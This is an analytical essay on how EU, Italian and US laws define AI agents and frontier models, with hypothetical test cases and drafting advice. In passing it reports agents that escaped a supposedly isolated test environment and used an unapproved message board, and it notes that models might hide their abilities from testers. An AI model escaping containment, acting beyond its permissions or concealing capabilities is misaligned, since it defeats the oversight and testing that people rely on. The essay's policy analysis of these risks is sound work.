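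The government's summary of the final texts, reproduced in ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 185 del 4 agosto 2026* (2026), mentions no definition of agents. According to the explanatory report on the draft, the Governo italiano's *Relazione illustrativa atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), the liability rules concern damage from the use of "AI systems". They therefore apply to an agent if it is an AI system. Italy could not have redefined that term for the purposes of the AI Act, because an EU regulation applies directly.

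An article on the legal directory Legal 500 (2026) concludes that agents are often AI systems, though lawyers must look at each product's design and function. It relies on the AI Act and the Commission's guidelines, with no separate Italian test.

The liability rules make it easier for injured people to win compensation. Under the June draft, they could obtain a system's technical documentation, sue in their local court and claim directly from the insurer. Courts would also presume that a breach of the AI Act's obligations had caused the damage unless the defendant proved otherwise. NT+ Diritto confirms that the final decree contains a presumption of this kind. This could greatly help people harmed by agents, because they can rarely show why an agent took one step out of hundreds.

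However, the presumption applies only if there is a breach, and the AI Act imposes few duties for most agents. If an AI travel agent books the wrong flight, the customer may be unable to show a breach and have to prove causation without the presumption. The main duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment do not begin until December 2027, so the rule as drafted will help few people harmed by agents before then.

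The Commission proposed a similar presumption for the whole EU in 2022, in an AI Liability Directive that it formally withdrew in October 2025. According to Legal 500, the directive tied the presumption to fault, while the Italian draft ties it to non-compliance with the AI Act. Unlike the directive, the draft also covers crimes and companies' liability for them.

The decree on authorities' powers does not define agents, but the word "decision" limits which of their uses in hiring it prohibits. It prohibits employers from making decisions to hire, discipline or dismiss someone solely by automated means, and any dismissal that breaks this rule is void. Before final approval, the government specified that searching for and selecting candidates is not a final hiring decision, even if it excludes people from later stages. An assistant that rejects 390 of 400 applicants with no human involved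 therefore does not break this rule, though it is still high-risk under the AI Act and subject to data protection law.

### Official guidance and the charges in *Mind the Gap*

In their March 2026 survey *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. Of the eleven texts they compared, the AI Act is the only law and one is an academic paper. The others include guidance from Singapore, New Zealand and New South Wales. They checked each text for technical errors against documentation from Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta.

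This method has two weaknesses. Several of the texts, including the AI Act and NIST's risk framework, do not define agents, so the survey judges their general definitions of AI systems by how well they describe agents. The survey also takes its standard of comparison from companies that sell agents, which know how their products work but have an interest in which products a law covers.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reserves the term "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents. Osmond and Jego object convincingly that a single system with tools can already act by itself. A rule limited to the Supervisor's category would not cover a single coding assistant that can delete a company's files.

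The first of their three broader charges is that officials confuse a model's capability with the design of the system around it. They cite the G7's guiding principles, which focus on "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". This is a fair criticism of a text about agents, but the G7 also wanted to cover dangers that need no agent, such as expert advice on weapons. Capability also matters for agents, since a weak model in the same loop would probably not have found the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited at Hugging Face.

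The second criticism is that officials describe statistical prediction as if it were thought. The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, writes that agents can "plan, reason, take actions and learn" and warns that their purposes may be too broad. Osmond and Jego object that an agent's instructions and tools strictly limit what it can do. They argue that if an agent reads too much personal data, its developer gave it too much access.

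This advice is useful to lawmakers because an inspector can check permissions but not thoughts. But the claim about strict limits is too strong. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the agents in the Hugging Face attack escaped a supposedly isolated test environment, and more than 1,200 of them used a message board that nobody had approved. One can still blame OpenAI for the faulty isolation, but its intended permissions did not limit what the agents did. "Plan" can also describe behaviour, such as breaking a task into steps, without implying that software thinks.

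The survey's own definition uses similar language, describing an agentic AI system as one that pursues defined goals by "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions" with access to tools, external systems and other agents. The system must also adapt "based on human feedback". Read literally, the definition excludes an agent that works alone overnight and corrects itself only from error messages. It also leaves out the loop, which the survey's argument depends on.

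### Autonomy as a scale

The third criticism is that officials treat autonomy as a matter of degree. The AI Act refers to "varying levels of autonomy", and NIST describes a range from fully manual to fully autonomous. Osmond and Jego hold that software either runs a model in a loop with tools or does not. They warn that if regulators reserve the term "agentic AI" for the top two of five levels, the rules will not cover agents at the third level, which already plan and carry out tasks with tools.

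The warning is sound when a level determines whether a law applies, but a law can also use levels to set how much it requires. Suppose three companies use the same invoice assistant. The first approves every payment, the second lets the assistant pay up to €200 without approval, and the third sets no limit. All three assistants run the same loop, which is a good reason to make all three companies keep records. Other requirements can differ, since only the third assistant could empty its company's account overnight.

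Article 14 of the AI Act already requires human oversight of a high-risk system to be in proportion to its risks, its "level of autonomy" and its context of use. A law on agents could similarly use the loop to determine which products it covers and a scale to determine how strict the duties are. A developer that moved its product down a level would then escape only some of the duties.

Such a scale would work best if it measured an agent's permissions, including how much it may spend, how many steps it may take before someone checks its work, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Osmond and Jego also want regulators to look at permissions. Customers can change these settings after purchase, so some duties would have to fall on the deployer. If the second company removed its €200 limit, it would take on the stricter duties even though the provider's software had not changed.

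## Six systems tested against every definition

The same product can fall under one of these laws but not another. Six hypothetical systems show where this happens. All six examples are set at the end of 2026 and involve companies that do business in both the EU and California.

- The leading model is a general language model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, the best on sale.
- The distilled model is also general, took 8 × 10^24 operations and equals the best model of a year ago.
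- The biology model took 10^24 operations, designs proteins better than any other model and does little else.
- The coding agent is a start-up's product, built on the leading model, that edits files and runs programs by itself.
- The office workflow sends each incoming e-mail to the leading model once, gets back one of five categories and forwards the e-mail to the matching department.
- The unreleased model took 10^27 operations and is stronger than the leading model, but its developer is still testing it.

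The table takes its American definition of an agent from the description in Senator Warner's booklet, which has no legal force. His bill would exclude all six systems because it covers only software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform.

| System | "Frontier AI" in CADA | "AI agent" in CADA | Model with systemic risk in the AI Act | "Frontier model" in SB 53 | "AI agent" in Warner's booklet |
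|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distilled model | Disputed: "approach" has no margin | No | Only if the Commission designates it | No | No |
| Biology model | Probably not: depends on how one counts tasks | No | No: too narrow | No | No |
| Coding agent | Disputed: the conditions may apply to the model or the product | Yes | No, but its model is | No, but its model is | Yes |
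| Office workflow | Disputed, for the same reason | Disputed: "as needed" and "adapt" are unclear | No, but its model is | No, but its model is | Probably: following preset rules is enough |
| Unreleased model | Yes | No | Disputed: research exclusion | Yes | No |

### Reasons for the disputed results

The distilled model is one year behind the best, which may be close enough for CADA but not for the AI Act's capability test. It is also below the Act's compute threshold, but not by much. If its developer had failed to count another 2.5 × 10^24 operations spent generating private training data, the correct total would be 1.05 × 10^25 and the presumption would apply. The Commission could also designate the model. California cannot designate models, and this one used only 8% of the compute that SB 53 requires.

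The biology model's status under CADA depends on whether predicting a protein's structure, designing a new protein and estimating the effect of a mutation count as three tasks or one. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act favour treating them as one. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, writing for the policy programme Aspen Digital, note that the guidelines exclude models that only generate music or sharpen images, even if their training compute is above the indicative figure. The Commission also could not designate the biology model as having systemic risk, even if it were very good at designing viruses, because the Act limits that category to general-purpose models.

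President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, handled this case better. It set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A model trained on such data with 10^24 operations would have exceeded the lower threshold tenfold.

The coding agent and the office workflow are both frontier AI if CADA's conditions apply only to the model inside them. If the product itself must meet the conditions, the workflow does not qualify, and the coding agent's status depends on whether programming counts as one task or several.

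SB 53 and the AI Act's systemic-risk class cover only models. Adams and colleagues warn that SB 53 may not cover the software around a model, such as safety filters and routers that choose between models, or groups of small models that are more capable together. Sexton likewise expects that rules for models will not cover agentic products such as OpenAI Codex and Claude Cowork. This matters for the coding agent because the start-up, not the model's developer, decides which files the agent is allowed to delete.

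The unreleased model is frontier AI because it exceeds the state of the art, and SB 53 has applied to its developer since training began. Under the AI Act, its status depends on whether the exclusion for research and testing applies. The unreleased model could also affect the leading model's status, because the AI Act compares models with the capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced ones. If private test results count as recorded, the leading model may no longer match the most advanced models, and its provider would have no way to know. The leading model would then stay in the class only because of its training compute.

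### The same systems a year later

If the six systems stayed the same for a year while competitors released much stronger models, the distilled model would be two years behind and very probably excluded under CADA, and the leading model would go from a clear case to a disputed one. No system's status would change under SB 53. The leading model would also stay in the AI Act's class, because its compute would still exceed the threshold.

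A test tied to the state of the art thus stops covering old models without any amendment, but companies have to follow their competitors' results to know whether their own models are covered. Sexton's May 2026 list of frontier models shows how much judgement this takes. It has seven models from seven companies, including Mistral Large 3 from France. A list of only the models level with the best would have been shorter, and CADA does not specify which method the Commission would use.

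A system's classification lasts longer under a fixed threshold, but more ordinary models exceed the threshold over time. Sexton cites a projection that by 2030, 357 models will exceed the EU's threshold and 239 will exceed California's, which is ten times higher. About two-thirds of the models above the EU's threshold would then also be above California's. In mid-2025, at least 30 models exceeded the EU's threshold and a handful exceeded California's, so the difference between the thresholds would affect a much smaller share of models in 2030 than it did then.

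### When to pay for precision

Lawyers call an exact provision a rule and an open one a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the American legal economist Louis Kaplow, distinguishes them by when someone works out what the law requires. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because the lawmaker decides how fast is too fast before anyone drives, whereas a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a court decides this afterwards.

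A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to study the problem and settle it in advance. A standard takes more work to use, since companies pay lawyers to predict how an authority will decide and the authority has to work out an answer for each case. The more often similar cases arise, the more a rule justifies the initial work.

Suppose a compute threshold costs €3 million to research and negotiate, and saves €100,000 per model in legal advice and official time. It recovers its cost after 30 models. But if technical progress makes the threshold useless after a year, and only ten models come near it in that time, it saves only €1 million. When technology changes fast, lawmakers therefore have more reason to use a standard, unless they can find a rule that lasts or is cheap to update.

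This argument is stronger for models near the frontier, which are few and very different from each other, than for agents. Thousands of companies might ask whether a fixed workflow that uses a model in one step is an agent. If a law on agents imposed duties, its drafters could save these companies money by answering that question once.

Kaplow also pointed out that a rule can have many conditions and a standard can depend on a single question. For example, the biology model falls outside the AI Act's systemic-risk class because of an open phrase about generality, while Biden's two numerical thresholds would have covered it.

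Timing affects safety as well as cost. A court that examines an accident knows more than lawmakers did when they wrote the law, but it rules too late to prevent that accident. The developer of the unreleased model needs to know before testing begins whether it must keep the model off the internet. An imperfect threshold that the developer can check in advance may prevent more harm than an accurate ruling two years later.

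The AI Act combines both approaches. Its definition of a general-purpose model is a standard, and the Commission's guidelines add numbers that the Commission can change without amending the Act. Lenhart and colleagues think this gives up some certainty for flexibility, and they expect the guidelines to lag slightly behind the newest models even with that flexibility. They also find that the guidelines never explain how well a model must perform to do its tasks "competently". The word seems to imply that only competent models are dangerous, but they observe that incompetence in people is often a reason to regulate.

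### Why vague terms cost less in a funding law

CADA's vague wording does limited harm because an applicant for computing time gets an answer before making its main investment. Article 24 of the European Commission's draft requires penalties only for cloud providers that break the sovereignty rules, and those rules use neither definition.

A developer usually has to act before it knows whether the rules cover its model. Suppose a company has a turnover of €2 billion, and its lawyers see a one-in-five chance that a court would put its model in a regulated class. At the AI Act's maximum of 3% of turnover, the fine would be €60 million, so the expected cost of ignoring the rules is up to €12 million. The company might pay for safety work that lawmakers never meant to require of it, or keep the model off the European market. A competitor with the same legal advice might take the risk and save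 the money.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem without making the definition precise. They could let developers ask for a binding decision before training or release, or limit fines to companies that ignored an earlier warning. Both measures would bring a law with penalties closer to CADA, under which the authority decides first. They would also require officials who can answer quickly, which is harder if thousands of companies ask whether their software is an agent.

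### Staying out and getting in

Companies have a reason to avoid definitions that impose duties on them. Lenhart and colleagues warn that the AI Act's compute threshold may encourage developers to optimise their models to stay below it instead of making them safer. The distilled model shows that they can do so with little loss of capability. Developers would find it harder to avoid a capability test by changing the training method, but they could test a model carelessly and miss what it can do. Lenhart and colleagues add that sophisticated models might hide their abilities from testers.

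A funding law gives companies a reason to seek a label they would avoid under a regulatory law. Adams and colleagues describe "AI washing", in which companies label ordinary software as AI to attract money or prestige, and see it as a risk of the US Department of Defense's very broad definition. If CADA's programmes paid for agents directly, the owner of the office workflow would have a reason to call it an agent. A consortium could likewise present only the benchmarks on which its model comes closest to the frontier, but the Commission can counter this by choosing the tests itself.

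To keep a token confirmation button from taking a product out of a definition of agents, drafters could borrow from the California privacy agency's 2025 rules on automated decisions. Under these rules, which Adams and colleagues reproduce, a person counts as involved only if they:

- know how to interpret and use the system's output
- analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

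An employee who approves 400 payments in ten minutes would clearly fail the second condition. The Californian rules also exclude spreadsheets, calculators and spam filters, as long as they do not replace human decisions. A similar exclusion could cover the office workflow while it only forwards e-mails, but not if the company used it to reject insurance claims.

### Who decides, and who can change the wording

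| | CADA's two definitions | AI Act's systemic-risk class | SB 53's "frontier model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies the test first | The Commission, when it selects projects | The developer, by estimating compute | The developer, by counting compute |
| Who resolves disputes | EU courts | The Commission, then EU courts | Californian courts |
| What can change without new legislation | Annex I, but not the definitions | The compute threshold, benchmarks and guidelines | Nothing in the definition |
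| Planned review | After four years, then every five | Threshold updates when necessary | Recommendations every year |

The European Commission could amend CADA's Annex I fairly quickly, though it would first have to consult national experts. Parliament and the Council would then have two months to object. Either could extend that period by three months, and either could also withdraw the Commission's power to amend the annex. Changing a definition would probably take much longer, because it requires the full legislative procedure. The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force.

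The AI Act is the most flexible of the three because the Commission can change the threshold and designate individual models. This also gives the Commission the most discretion, so companies depend more on its judgement and on the courts that review it.

US courts used to accept a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* in 2024. Adams and colleagues conclude that Congress must now get its definitions right in the statute itself. This goes slightly too far, because Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to set a threshold, as the FRONTIER Act would. Without such a clause, a court would have the final say on what "minimal human oversight" means.

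### How definitions move between laws

Adams and colleagues found that lawmakers often reuse definitions in laws with quite different aims. They warn most clearly about the definition in the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act, which in 2018 became the first federal statutory definition of AI in the United States. The definition has five alternative parts, one of which covers any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". Read broadly, this part includes basic statistical models.

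The definition's breadth suited the Department of Defense, which wanted to coordinate and fund many kinds of projects. It worked badly when other lawmakers used the definition as a template for regulation, because companies needed to know what was covered. Congress adopted a different definition in 2020, based on the OECD's, but a 2022 statute and a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office still refer to the old one.

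Colorado's 2024 law on AI defines an AI system using the OECD's updated wording but omits the sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness. The definition is very broad, so the law uses other terms to narrow its scope. Most duties apply only to systems used for "consequential decisions" in areas such as jobs, housing and health care, and the law generally excludes calculators and spell-checkers. Lawmakers elsewhere who copied only the definition would lose these limits.

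A definition can spread even if its bill fails. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 never passed Congress, but its definition of an "automated decision system" influenced bills in Washington State, Connecticut and California. CADA's definitions could spread the same way. The draft has been public since June 2026, and other drafters can copy it whether or not Parliament and the Council keep the wording.

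The handbook's closing essay, *When Not to Define AI*, recommends first asking whether a law needs to define AI at all. Discrimination, unsafe products and invasions of privacy are older than AI, and a law can prohibit them whatever technology causes them. The essay cites American telecommunications law, which lawmakers designed around telephone calls that each used a dedicated circuit. When computer networks began sending data in separate packets, regulators struggled to fit these networks into the existing categories.

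The essay also treats the difficulty of defining AI as a useful signal. Many laws already use terms such as "developer" and "consequential decision" to determine who must do what, and in some cases those terms may be enough. A ban on breaking into computers, for instance, needs no definition of an agent. Doing without a definition works less well for duties that apply before any harm occurs. If lawmakers want certain developers to secure their models during testing, they have to identify those developers, because a rule for everyone who writes software would be far too broad.

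### If a later law reused CADA's wording

Suppose that in 2028 the EU required companies to register and test any "frontier AI" or "AI agent", as CADA defines them, and to report accidents involving them. The law would clearly cover the unreleased model, which would close a possible gap in the AI Act, but it would probably not cover the biology model. The owner of the office workflow that sorts e-mail would need legal advice on whether to register it. The start-up might have to register its coding agent as both frontier AI and an AI agent.

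The new duties would also affect the funding programme. If a consortium had won computing time by arguing that its model approached the state of the art, it could hardly deny this once the safety duties applied, because its application would be evidence against it. Some developers might then avoid applying, or describe their projects more modestly, which would make it harder for the Commission to pick the best projects.

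If the 2028 law borrowed its definition by referring to Article 2 of CADA, any later change to that article would normally carry over. Parliament and the Council might widen "frontier AI" to help European projects that had fallen behind, and so impose safety duties on companies nobody had meant to regulate. Copying the words into the new law would prevent this, but the same term could come to mean different things in two EU laws.

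A law that imposes duties would therefore need its own limits, even if it kept CADA's terms. For frontier AI, it could specify the margin, date and tests missing from CADA's definition, and add a separate threshold for narrow models with dangerous abilities. For agents, it could apply only to systems that can spend money, change files or contact people without meaningful human review. It would then cover the coding agent, which can change files, and exclude the workflow as long as the workflow only forwarded e-mails within the company.
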